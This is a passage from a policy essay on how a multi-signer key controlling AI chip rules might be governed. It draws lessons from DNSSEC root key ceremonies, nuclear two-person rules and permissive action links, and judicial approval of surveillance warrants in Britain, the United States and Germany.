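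A router's owner can turn off the checks, but a policy chip's owner couldn't, so a chip that missed a key change would stop when its rules expired. It is also hard to know in advance which devices are ready. ICANN postponed the first replacement of the root key from 2017 to 2018 because its measurements were too noisy. Two days before the second replacement, Huston (2026) was still asking in *Rolling the root key* how many resolvers trusted the new key. Readiness would be easier to measure for AI chips if their guarantee processors could send signed reports of which keys they trust.

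The next replacement will also change the algorithm. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the current RSA key in 2029. Neither algorithm is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

### What the operator can do alone

If five of the seven officers refuse to take part, ICANN can't meet the 3-of-7 rule, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) gives staff a way around them. If the officers are unavailable and there is no time to postpone, staff may either ask them to send their box keys or drill the boxes open and film the drilling. If neither facility is accessible, staff generate a temporary root key in another HSM elsewhere.

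The procedure covers unforeseen events beyond the operator's control and does not mention officers who refuse on principle. The Policy Management Authority, a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, decides whether to invoke it, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). Five officers who stayed away in protest could therefore delay a signing and embarrass ICANN, but probably couldn't prevent it.

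The officers are much more useful against secret misuse. An employee trying to use the key secretly would have to get past colleagues, two safes, cameras, sealed bags and the seismic sensors that RIPE NCC (2020) describes. Davies says undetected access is the main threat the design addresses, because ICANN can replace the root key once it knows about a break-in.

IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception. This is good evidence that staff follow the written rules, but weaker evidence that outsiders keep control, because the Policy Management Authority changed those rules on 6 April 2020 to permit the staff-only ceremony held 17 days later.

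An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it. ICANN can publish an interim root key within 48 hours, but resolver operators then get at least 30 days' notice before it takes over. If the old key can no longer be used to authenticate the new one, operators have to install the new key by hand. Operators who distrusted the new key could leave it out or turn off DNSSEC. AI chip owners would have no such choice, because the chips are meant to restrict even unwilling owners. If a president's staff drilled open the court panel's deposit box on live television, the public would know, but the chips would still accept a signature made with its contents.

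### Verisign's key and American territory

The officers have little influence over what the root zone contains. Verisign alone holds the zone signing key, so it could sign a version in which .ua pointed to the wrong servers, and resolvers would accept it. The officers wouldn't detect this at the ceremony, because the list of keys would still be correct. Staff and officers could decline to approve Verisign's next key, but Verisign would already have the signatures for the current quarter.

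Contracts and public scrutiny restrain Verisign. Anyone can read the root zone, so a false entry would soon be noticed, although a false copy sent to a single victim would be harder to spot. Until 2016 the US Department of Commerce also had to authorise every change. A country would recreate the weakness of relying on a single signer if it split the key for rulesets among five signers but let one agency sign individual customers' licences.

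An officer who attends ceremonies in Culpeper describes the role in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The officer watches every step, inspects seals and serial numbers, and unlocks a box, while ICANN staff carry out the signing. The officer is mostly checking procedure. This works because there is almost nothing to judge in the request except whether the keys came from Verisign, which is confirmed by reading out the 32 words.

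In July 2025, the same officer worried that both facilities were in the United States, within "a single political jurisdiction", and suggested adding one near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) reports that ICANN still held its August 2026 ceremony in El Segundo. The American government could keep the officers out by closing the buildings or refusing entry to foreigners. In 2020, ICANN discussed special guidance with the government in case it needed help to keep access to its facilities. Davies has raised the possibility of more sites, but notes that each one would be another target and would lie unused for longer between ceremonies.

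The same problem is more severe for a domestic policy key. Its signers, their guards and their budgets would all be inside one state, and moving an HSM to Geneva would give a foreign government some power over the country's chips.

### Ukraine's request to remove Russian domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. He also asked for help revoking the security certificates of websites under those domains, and for root servers in Russia to be shut down. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN had to stay neutral, that no agreed policy allowed it to disconnect a country's domains on its own, and that it had no power over the certificates.

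ICANN's refusal to remove .ru did not depend on the split root key. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) sets out how an entry in the root zone changes. The operator of the top-level domain submits a request, PTI validates it, and Verisign implements it. If ICANN had agreed to remove .ru, Verisign could have deleted the entry and signed the updated zone with the zone signing key. ICANN would not have needed to take the HSMs out of their safes or consult a Crypto Officer. The officers could have protested only by refusing to sign the next quarter's keys, which would have endangered DNSSEC for every country.

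ICANN's rules and its leaders' motives restrained it, and neither depends on how many cards an HSM requires. The rules let a domain's operator, but not a hostile government, request changes, and the leaders wanted to keep those rules. They probably also feared that Russia, China and others would set up rival root zones if ICANN took sides in a war.

A single refusal doesn't show how strong the institution is, though, because Ukraine had no way to punish ICANN for saying no. An American demand would be a much harder test, since ICANN's headquarters and both its key facilities are within reach of US courts and police. The signers of a domestic policy key would face that test from the start, because the president making the demand would govern the country they live in.

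### What a chip policy key could borrow

Chip-policy signers could easily adopt the ceremony's working methods, such as published scripts, sealed bags, a second site and a hash that several people compare aloud. The root key's signatures need renewing every quarter and have not lapsed since 2010, which suggests that routine deadlock is manageable. An AI chip with three-month rules would need renewals at the same interval.

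The record is much weaker evidence about capture. If the chance of a successful theft had been 17 percent every year, the chance of getting through 16 years without one would still be about 5 percent (0.83¹⁶), so the clean record only makes annual risks above 17 percent unlikely. It also covers only thefts that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many people have tried, and there may have been few attempts, because a thief who wanted to redirect internet users might find it easier to attack a single website's domain.

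A country should not copy the ceremonies' use of a shared safe. If the trade department kept all five signers' cards in its own building, the president could have the safe drilled open to get them. Each signer should instead keep an HSM on its own premises and produce a separate signature there. The signers would then also not have to travel to the same room.

The signers would need to check what an update does, as well as its seals, hash and origin. Suppose the trade department submits an update that lowers the ceiling on training runs, with an exemption for one data centre deep in the file. The bags are intact, the hash matches, and the file came from the trade department. A judge who checked only what a Crypto Officer checks would approve it. To catch the exemption, the court panel would need its own engineers, the source text of the rule, and enough time to run the update on test chips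 and see which customers it affected.

Signing several quarters in advance, as ICANN did in 2020, would protect chips from a missed ceremony. However, the court panel would have approved nine months of renewals without knowing what would happen in that time. Whoever stored the signed renewals could keep an exemption in force until the last one expired, even if the court had changed its mind. One or two spare renewals containing only the baseline ruleset would be safer.

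Speed is the hardest requirement to reconcile with a ceremony. IANA's policy requires the operator to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice, which is fine for a list of keys that everyone expects. But a government that discovered a dangerous training run might want new limits within hours. When a change is urgent, the root system allows the operator to act alone for a while. In chip policy, that would mean giving emergency power to the executive, the branch most likely to abuse it. Signers with HSMs in their own offices could respond in an hour or two, but they would also have to judge the update in that time.

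## Two-person rules and coded locks in nuclear command

Nuclear-armed states have dealt with a harsher version of this conflict between speed and control since 1945. A leader under attack may have only minutes to decide, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons should always fire when a legitimate leader orders it and never otherwise. For a policy key, deadlock would violate the "always" requirement, and capture or theft would violate the "never" requirement.

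### Authority and ability

*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them, a distinction that talk of a "nuclear button" obscures. Authority is the legal or political right to order their use, and ability is the physical means of using them. A president may have authority over thousands of weapons without being able to launch one personally. A missile crew has much of the ability but none of the authority.

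The two-person rule divides the ability to use nuclear weapons between people. In some forms, two people have to act at the same moment or enter separate parts of a code. In others, a second official verifies each step, or missiles and warheads have separate chains of command. Lewis and Tertrais report that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to require two people at certain points.

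Nuclear command uses an authentication code to show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, and a separate enabling code to unlock the missile or warhead. A policy key would combine these functions, because a valid signature both proves who approved an update and makes the chip accept it. No crew would be in between to hesitate, so any refusal would have to come before the last signature.

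### Crews that vote

In the United States, nobody may approach a nuclear weapon alone, according to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the more elaborate rule for firing Minuteman missiles, which sit in underground silos. Five crews of two officers share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. When an order arrives, each crew opens a safe and compares the code inside with the one in the order. The officers enter the number of the attack plan, unlock the missiles with codes from the order, and turn their keys together at the set time. Each crew's key turn counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles.

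A rogue crew therefore can't launch alone. In policy-key terms, this is a 2-of-5 rule in which each signer is a pair of people who must agree. Launching takes four officers from two complete crews. Blocking a launch also takes four, each from a different crew. Six officers from only three crews couldn't block it, because the other two crews could still launch. The low threshold suits a force that has to work after an attack has destroyed some of its launch centres, but a country worried mainly about capture would choose a higher one.

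One officer's refusal may have mattered a great deal on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to Anderson, three senior officers had to agree, and Vasily Arkhipov refused. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade rather than a member of Savitsky's crew, which probably made it easier for him to refuse.

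Adding more people doesn't always add protection. Five independent checks that each miss one error in ten should together miss only one in 100,000. But in 2007, the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours when it mistakenly flew them on cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana. It had about five checks in place, and Anderson describes how all of them failed. Handlers used an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew didn't wait for the inspection to finish or look through the small windows that show whether a warhead is real. The control centre didn't check the numbers the driver called in, and the navigator didn't look at the wing with the live missiles.

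People who expect a colleague to catch a mistake tend to check less carefully. Five signers who review the same policy update could fail in the same way if the court panel and the defence department's engineers each assume the other has read the file. Requiring each office to record what it tested before it sees anyone else's signature would help.

### Locks that keep the code elsewhere

Around 1960, American nuclear bombs were loaded on the aircraft of NATO allies, ready for take-off. Anderson quotes a description of a German airfield where the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When inspectors asked the sentry how he would stop a pilot who took off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

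The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, recommended electronic locks after inspecting NATO bases. President Kennedy ordered them in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) for weapons assigned to NATO, whether with American or allied forces. He issued the order on 6 June, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

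The locks became known as permissive action links, or PALs. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for them, in order of increasing difficulty:

1. protecting weapons from a single psychotic individual
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
4. making weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized them.

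Wiesner expected the available locks to be "probably decisive" against lone individuals and to deter unauthorised use by troops. The locks could not fully achieve the fourth aim until engineers developed weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner wrote that the combination could be held at any level of command, even by the American officer guarding the weapon. In an emergency, a headquarters could release it to that officer, which would restore the earlier readiness and weak control. The lock could therefore give control to whoever had the combination, whether the president or a junior officer. An HSM that stores a signing key has the same limitation.

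The armed forces strongly opposed PALs, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). Officers resented the suggestion that they were untrustworthy and feared a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. They later accepted PALs because they could place locked weapons nearer the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Installation was still slow. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no PAL in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

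### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, later claimed that everyone knew the combination to the missiles' locks. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, writes that the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, set the code to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had made sure the locks were installed. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

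The Air Force denied the claim in a document it prepared for Congress in 2014. It stated that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with passages from the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual states that the code switches on the launch centre's enabling panel "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch that enabled the missiles, but none for entering a code. The March 1978 version added one. According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, new equipment would remove the enabling code from the launch centre, so crews would have to wait for the code to arrive with the launch order.

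This is strong evidence for Blair's main point that, before the change, crews didn't need a secret number from higher command to fire. Part of the disagreement may be about terms. Anderson notes that some people regard the zeros as only a "use control code", so the Air Force may have meant a different code. But its denial, as Blair quotes it, does not explain why the checklist changed.

The change was partly meant to save money. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant each crew would work shifts more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. Blair writes that crews had already been doing this in violation of the two-person rule. Because a sleeping officer could not watch the other, the command needed a technical barrier instead.

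A launch still took two crews, so one officer could not start a war alone. But the all-zero codes removed the one physical check that higher command controlled, apparently without the defence secretary's knowledge. A policy chip would have the same fault if a manufacturer's key still worked after assembly, perhaps without the responsible minister's knowledge. The signers should therefore have their own engineers test whether production chips reject updates with too few signatures.

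### One person at the top

None of these controls limits the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), the president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and the advisers must then transmit and implement the order. A code on a card known as the "biscuit" proves the president's identity to the command centre but does not show that anyone else agrees. The centre then sends the crews a short message that includes the unlock codes.

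The president's authority over the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff wrote by hand that the next bomb was not to be used without "express authority from the President". President Truman said in 1948 that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Physical controls came later and served the same purpose. In *The President and the Bomb* (2016), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the command system exists to enable presidential orders, so people who look to it for a check on the president misunderstand it.

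A country could repeat this history with AI chips. Moving the policy key from the manufacturer to the president would protect chip owners from a rogue employee. Rules requiring two officials to handle every HSM would prevent theft, but the president could still order those officials to sign anything.

Some former commanders think people would act as a check where the equipment does not. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unprompted launch order would ask the president why, and that they must refuse an illegal order. Missile crews could hardly do the same, because they receive no explanation and presume orders are lawful. Wellerstein considers it "wishful thinking" to expect even Strategic Command to disobey. In 1973 the Air Force removed Major Harold Hering after he asked how a launch officer could know that an order came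 from a sane president.

No president has tested either view. For a policy key, Kehler's argument would support giving signers the source text of a rule and time to question it. Hering's case suggests they would also need protection from being fired for questioning it.

### Washington, 1974

In the days before Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly worried that the president was unstable. Knight-Boyle writes that Schlesinger told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a launch order. Wellerstein doubts the story. He writes that no historian has substantiated it and that such an instruction would have been unconstitutional. A reader's comment on Wellerstein's article quotes the *New York Times* obituary of Schlesinger, which reported that he had confirmed the story years later. His recollection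 is some evidence that he gave the instruction, but it doesn't show whether officers would have complied.

The locks would not have helped Schlesinger, because a genuine presidential order comes with the codes that open them. He could have stopped an order only if officers called him and then obeyed him instead of the president. They had no duty to do so, and Nixon could have dismissed him. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, also had no legal power to stop an order, but around the end of Donald Trump's first term he took a similar step and advised officials in the nuclear chain to call him if one came.

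An informal check like this is hard to rely on or limit. If Schlesinger's instruction had worked, two unelected officials would have gained a veto with no legal basis. The equivalent for chip policy would be the head of the trade department privately telling the HSM's operators to ignore the president, which might prevent an abuse of power but could equally begin one.

### Moscow, August 1991

In 1971 the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union, which declined it. According to Bellovin, the Soviets preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Their controls relied on the military, the KGB and a political officer.

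On 18 August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms cut the telephone lines to his holiday home in Crimea and held him there. Officers near him had a briefcase containing a communications terminal through which he could authorise nuclear use. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff had briefcases too. Yazov and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, were both among the plotters, so the leaders of two institutions that were supposed to watch each other were working together.

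The briefcases could only send permission to the General Staff, which would then have had to order the forces to launch. Cutting Gorbachev off therefore isolated the person with legal authority but left the ability to launch with the military. Some Western analysts believed that the General Staff could have sent launch orders without him. The plotters showed no sign of wanting a launch, and the coup collapsed within three days, after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament. The outcome depended much more on the plotters' aims and the soldiers' restraint than on the briefcases.

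Some safeguards for policy chips, such as the 90-day objection period before four signers could remove the fifth, work only if the signer can communicate. A judge under house arrest without a telephone couldn't object, and the chips would treat the silence as consent. It would be safer to require the judge's explicit approval, or to let a court in another city object on the judge's behalf.

### Incirlik, July 2016

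Wiesner's fourth aim, keeping seized weapons useless, became a practical concern when part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government on the night of 15 July 2016. Incirlik Air Base in southern Turkey hosted American forces and, by independent estimates, about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs, though the United States does not confirm where it keeps such weapons. Tanker aircraft from the base had refuelled jets flown by the plotters, and the government arrested the base's Turkish commander. It also cut the base's mains electricity, so the Americans relied on generators for about a week.

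The bombs were in underground vaults in an area guarded by American troops. As far as anyone has reported, neither side in the coup tried to take them, so the locks weren't tested. If someone had taken a bomb, its PAL should have prevented a nuclear explosion. Under the design goal Anderson quotes, even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory should fail without the code. But a PAL cannot stop a government or a rebel unit from surrounding a vault and bargaining over its contents. Whether that happened depended on the guards, on relations between two allied governments, and on what the plotters wanted.

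Someone could likewise control access to a policy key without stealing it. An HSM might protect the key from theft, but a government could still stop the court panel from signing by cutting its electricity and network connection. Under a rule requiring every branch to sign, this would not help the president issue an update, but it would matter a great deal when the chips needed a renewal.

### Proposals for a second approver

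Most American proposals for new approvers concern first use, meaning a nuclear strike before an enemy has made one. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose that the defence secretary certify that an order comes from the president and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. Either could delegate the task, and the requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. They also want to ensure that officers obey a properly certified order, because they see insubordination as a danger too.

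Senator Ed Markey and six colleagues introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* in January 2025, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a House version the next day. The bill would require Congress to approve a first strike. In May, Representative Scott Peters introduced the *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, which would require the defence secretary to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal.

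| Proposal | Whose agreement the president would need | Could the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | defence secretary and attorney general | yes |
| Peters's bill | defence secretary | yes |
| Markey and Lieu's bill | Congress | no |
| An idea that the Arms Control Association describes | vice president and Speaker of the House | no |
| Lewis and Tertrais | nobody, but three senior officials could give advice | not applicable |

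The proposals that require only the defence secretary or the attorney general leave every approver under the president's control. A president could replace an official who refused, although that would take time and attract attention. The certifications would still help, because the law would support officers who refused an uncertified order. Knight-Boyle makes a similar objection to choosing the defence secretary, and adds that giving unelected officials a veto is democratically awkward.

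None of the bills has come close to passing. BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action on the Senate version since it was referred to committee on the day Markey introduced it. The House version was also still in committee in May 2026, according to WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). Markey also drafted an amendment that would have added the restriction to the fiscal 2026 defence bill. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that few members of Congress have signed on to such legislation and considers it unlikely to advance. Any bill not passed by the end of the current Congress in January 2027 will lapse. Even a successful bill would face constitutional objections, because the president is commander-in-chief.

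### The case from speed and deterrence

In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, the political scientist Rachel Whitlark (2019) opposes any formal second approver. She argues that one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress. If Congress delayed or refused, enemies might doubt that the United States would fight, and allies that rely on American protection might consider building their own weapons. Even the two certifications that Betts and Waxman want would add steps at a bad moment. Whitlark would prefer that officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime.

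Speed matters most when missiles are already in the air. A missile from Russia takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive, and Knight-Boyle reports estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. In an oral history for the National Park Service, Blair recalled that a Minuteman crew could fire within 60 seconds of receiving an order. But the main proposals exempt retaliation. A president who wants to strike first usually has more time, which command centre staff could use to ask questions.

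To apply the exemption, however, someone would have to decide whether an attack was under way, and Knight-Boyle warns that an argument about this could delay a response or confuse the chain of command. A second approver might also be dead or out of reach.

Whitlark's claim about credibility has less support. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel tend to emphasise collective decisions, and Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take such states less seriously. Lewis and Tertrais still reject a congressional veto, and prefer to require the president to consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when time allows. Knight-Boyle, who criticises sole authority, concludes that nobody has yet designed an acceptable replacement and that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the risk.

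### Why chip policy can be slower

Most of these objections are weaker when the decision concerns AI chips. A government that wants to lower a ceiling on training runs next quarter can wait two weeks for a court panel to read the file, and if the panel refuses, the old ceiling can stay in place. Even a dangerous training run would normally leave hours for a decision. A developer who knew that the signers needed two days might exploit the delay, but the country could still respond afterwards, whereas a nuclear strike on its missiles might leave it unable to.

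Renewals are the main exception, but their deadlines are known months ahead, and a baseline ruleset would make missing one less harmful. If a government allowed emergency limits to be issued with fewer signatures, it should be much more reluctant to allow this for exemptions, since few emergencies require one data centre to train a larger model than others are allowed to.

Signatures also have an advantage over unlock codes, because a signature on a policy update approves only that file, unless the file changes who may approve later ones. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, warn that a president who ordered a limited strike might also release a universal unlock code, in case communications failed later. Crews could then fire the rest of their missiles without another presidential order. Cancelling the code would mean physically carrying new ones to every base and submarine,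 which takes a day or more for silos and sometimes weeks for submarines.

The bills in Congress would change who has authority to order a first strike, but the launch equipment would still respond to the president's codes alone. Wellerstein suggested in a reply to a reader that a serious check would have to be built into the technology. Policy chips could have such a check from the start, because a chip that requires signatures from several branches enforces the legal rule in hardware.

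Nuclear planners have considered splitting keys to keep weapons usable after an attack, rather than to prevent misuse. From the late 1970s, they feared that a Soviet strike could kill the president and leave the American arsenal intact but useless. Anderson describes secret sharing as a way for surviving officials or commanders to arm weapons together. In the chapter's invented British example, two ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could recover the code. Military schemes typically require two of many keyholders, so that enough will survive. Having many keyholders makes it harder for an attack to disable the weapons but easier for someone to misuse them, which is the wrong balance for a policy key.

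Anderson warns that if a commander dies, the deputy must not end up with both halves of the key. The same problem arises in peacetime whenever a president appoints one person to run two agencies temporarily. If both agencies were signers, three people could satisfy a 4-of-5 rule. The chip would still count four valid signatures, so the law would have to bar anyone from holding two shares.

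## Courts, legislatures and agencies as second approvers

Surveillance approval is the closest existing practice to a signature split between branches of government. The US government needs a judge's consent for many wiretaps, though the president needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear strike. In Britain and Germany, a judge or a body chosen by parliament normally has to agree before the state secretly reads someone's messages. These approvers decide hundreds or thousands of requests a year, and some of the results are public.

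The comparison with wiretaps is inexact in two ways. Officials who are willing to break the law can tap a phone without a judge's consent, but a policy chip would reject a file that lacked the judge's signature. Also, when a judge refuses a wiretap, the target keeps using the phone, whereas refusing a renewal could shut down chips that many people need.

### Who asks and who agrees

Britain calls its system the "double lock". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister first decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the minister can issue the warrant only if the commissioner approves. The prime minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms and reappointed three of them in 2025, according to a newsletter from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO,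 2025). Removing a commissioner early normally takes a vote in both houses of Parliament.

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, rules on requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chief Justice selects its 11 members from ordinary federal judges in at least seven judicial circuits. The court usually hears only the government's side.

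When a German federal ministry orders surveillance, the G10 Commission decides whether the order is lawful and necessary. The commission is named after Article 10 of the constitution, which protects private letters and calls. A parliamentary control panel appoints the commission's members. A paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes this arrangement as an exceptional case in which parliament directly controls what an agency does.

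| | Who decides first | Who must agree | Who chooses the second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | a minister, or a police chief for some warrants | a Judicial Commissioner | the prime minister |
| United States | the Attorney General | a FISA Court judge | the Chief Justice |
| Germany | a federal ministry | the G10 Commission | a panel of the Bundestag |

All three are roughly 2-of-2 rules, so either side can block an action. In Britain, the prime minister, whose government seeks the warrants, also appoints the judges who review them.

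### Why refusals are rare

British commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight were for hacking into phones or computers, three for keeping legally privileged material, one for intercepting messages and one for a type of bulk personal data. In the categories where IPCO publishes both figures, commissioners considered about 7,200 applications, so they refused about 0.2 percent. They also asked for clarification in 93 cases and approved most of those applications after the applicant explained or revised them.

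The share of applications that the FISA Court changes or rejects depends heavily on whether one counts final or proposed applications. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight, or 3 percent. The courts' administrative office counts proposed applications, which the government must submit at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or rejected 39 percent. That figure includes proposals that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them.

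James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the FISA court, rejected the common charge that it is a rubber stamp. He said judges modify about 20 percent of applications, according to *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026). Judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the suspect, rather than the suspect's wife, will be using a computer.

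IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* treats the office's low refusal rate as a sign of careful applicants and rigorous judges. A sceptic could equally call it deference, and the rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose two agencies each submit 1,000 requests to their own judge, with four improper requests from the first agency and 100 from the second. If each judge catches two, both refuse 0.2 percent of requests, but the first lets two improper requests through and the second lets through 98.

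Checking approved requests afterwards can tell these cases apart. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024. In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, contained at least 17 significant errors or omissions. FISA Court judges had approved all four based on the facts the FBI gave them, and even a careful judge can miss omissions when hearing from only one party.

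Refusal counts would be almost useless for a policy key. A court panel that reviewed four updates a year and refused them at the British rate would refuse about one every 140 years. If it changed or rejected drafts at the FISA Court's rate, it would do so about three times every two years. Most of a judge's influence would therefore come before the file was final. A chip-policy law should give signers each draft at least a week early and keep a record of the changes they request, because the chips receive only the final version.

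The legislature's auditors could also test the signers by hiding an exemption in a draft. They would have to use a file that real chips reject, so that a careless panel could not approve an exemption that works.

### Documents and budgets

An approver can't review information that the government withholds. In 2023 Britain's foreign secretary refused to let the Investigatory Powers Commissioner see certain assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. The government released them only in September 2024, after the commissioner challenged the decision.

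The G10 Commission had less success. It asked to see a list of search terms that the US National Security Agency had supplied to Germany's foreign intelligence service, and the government refused. The commission went to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the constitution had made it responsible, as a body appointed by parliament, for approving or rejecting surveillance. The court held that the commission wasn't entitled to bring that kind of case (judgment reproduced in the legal database Omnilex, 2016).

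A simpler response for a court panel with a policy key would be to withhold its signature until it received the rule's full source text. That works for a new rule, but much less well for a renewal.

Budget cuts can also weaken an approver. Britain's home secretary decides on many warrants and also sets the budget of the judges who review them. That budget was £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 percent less than the year before, although requests for communications data (records of who contacted whom and when) had risen by 31.5 percent between 2020 and 2024. IPCO has already reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work, and it warns that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. It doesn't describe the cut as pressure on the judges, and public money was tight in general, but the arrangement would let a hostile home secretary apply such pressure. A court panel that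 needed engineers, guards and its own HSM would be more vulnerable to budget cuts than a judge who needs little equipment, so its funding should not depend on another signer.

### Acting first and asking later

All three systems let the executive start without the second approver in an emergency.

British ministers can issue an urgent warrant alone. A commissioner then has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse it. A warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could run for a full week, because Good Friday and Easter Monday don't count. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the commissioner can order material obtained under it to be destroyed.

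In the United States, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance but must tell a FISA Court judge and then apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally can't use what it collected. The original 1978 law set the deadline at 24 hours, and Congress extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

German law allows a ministry to begin surveillance before it informs the G10 Commission if waiting would be dangerous. The commission must meet at least once a month, and the ministry must cancel any order that the commission rejects. In a case described in a court decision on Omnilex (2025), the interior ministry ordered surveillance of a man's calls and post from November 2017 to April 2018, and the commission reviewed the order afterwards.

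A similar exception would greatly weaken a chip-signing rule. Suppose updates need four of five signers, but any three can issue an emergency update that lasts seven days. Three signers would then be enough for any abuse that takes less than a week, so a president who commands three of the signing agencies would need no one else's approval. Six days before an election, the president could declare an emergency and slow the opposition party's chips. Even if the court panel refused to confirm the update on the seventh day, voting would already be over.

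An unlawful exemption is harder to undo than an unlawful wiretap, where destroying the recording undoes part of the harm. The owner of a favoured data centre could train a model up to the legal limit, continue past it during the exempt week and keep the finished model. A judge could order the owner to delete it, but nobody could be sure that no copies remained.

People also tend to label more requests "urgent" when the label brings faster service. IPCO reports a growing number of requests for communications data in a category meant only for urgent operational needs, which has put its staff under pressure. This doesn't happen everywhere. In 2024, British law enforcement agencies marked only seven of their 1,187 authorisations for informants as urgent.

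A chip could enforce a narrower exception than any of these laws allows. Emergency updates could tighten general limits but not grant exemptions, single out customers or change the signers. After an emergency update lapsed, the chip could reject another for 90 days unless four signers approved it. Three agencies acting without a fourth signer could then control the limits for at most seven days in every 97, or about 7 percent of the time.

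### Congress as a signer

Nothing in the mathematics prevents a legislature from holding a share, but American constitutional law probably does.

The main obstacle is *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration law let either house of Congress cancel an official decision to allow a foreigner to stay. The House of Representatives used this power against Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa. The Supreme Court struck down the power 7–2, holding that when Congress changes someone's legal rights, both houses must pass the measure and the president must have a chance to veto it. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress had put similar vetoes into nearly 200 laws because they were a useful check on the executive, but the majority said that being useful did not make the procedure constitutional.

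A legislative office that refused to sign a policy update would block an executive decision without a new law, much as the House did in Chadha's case.

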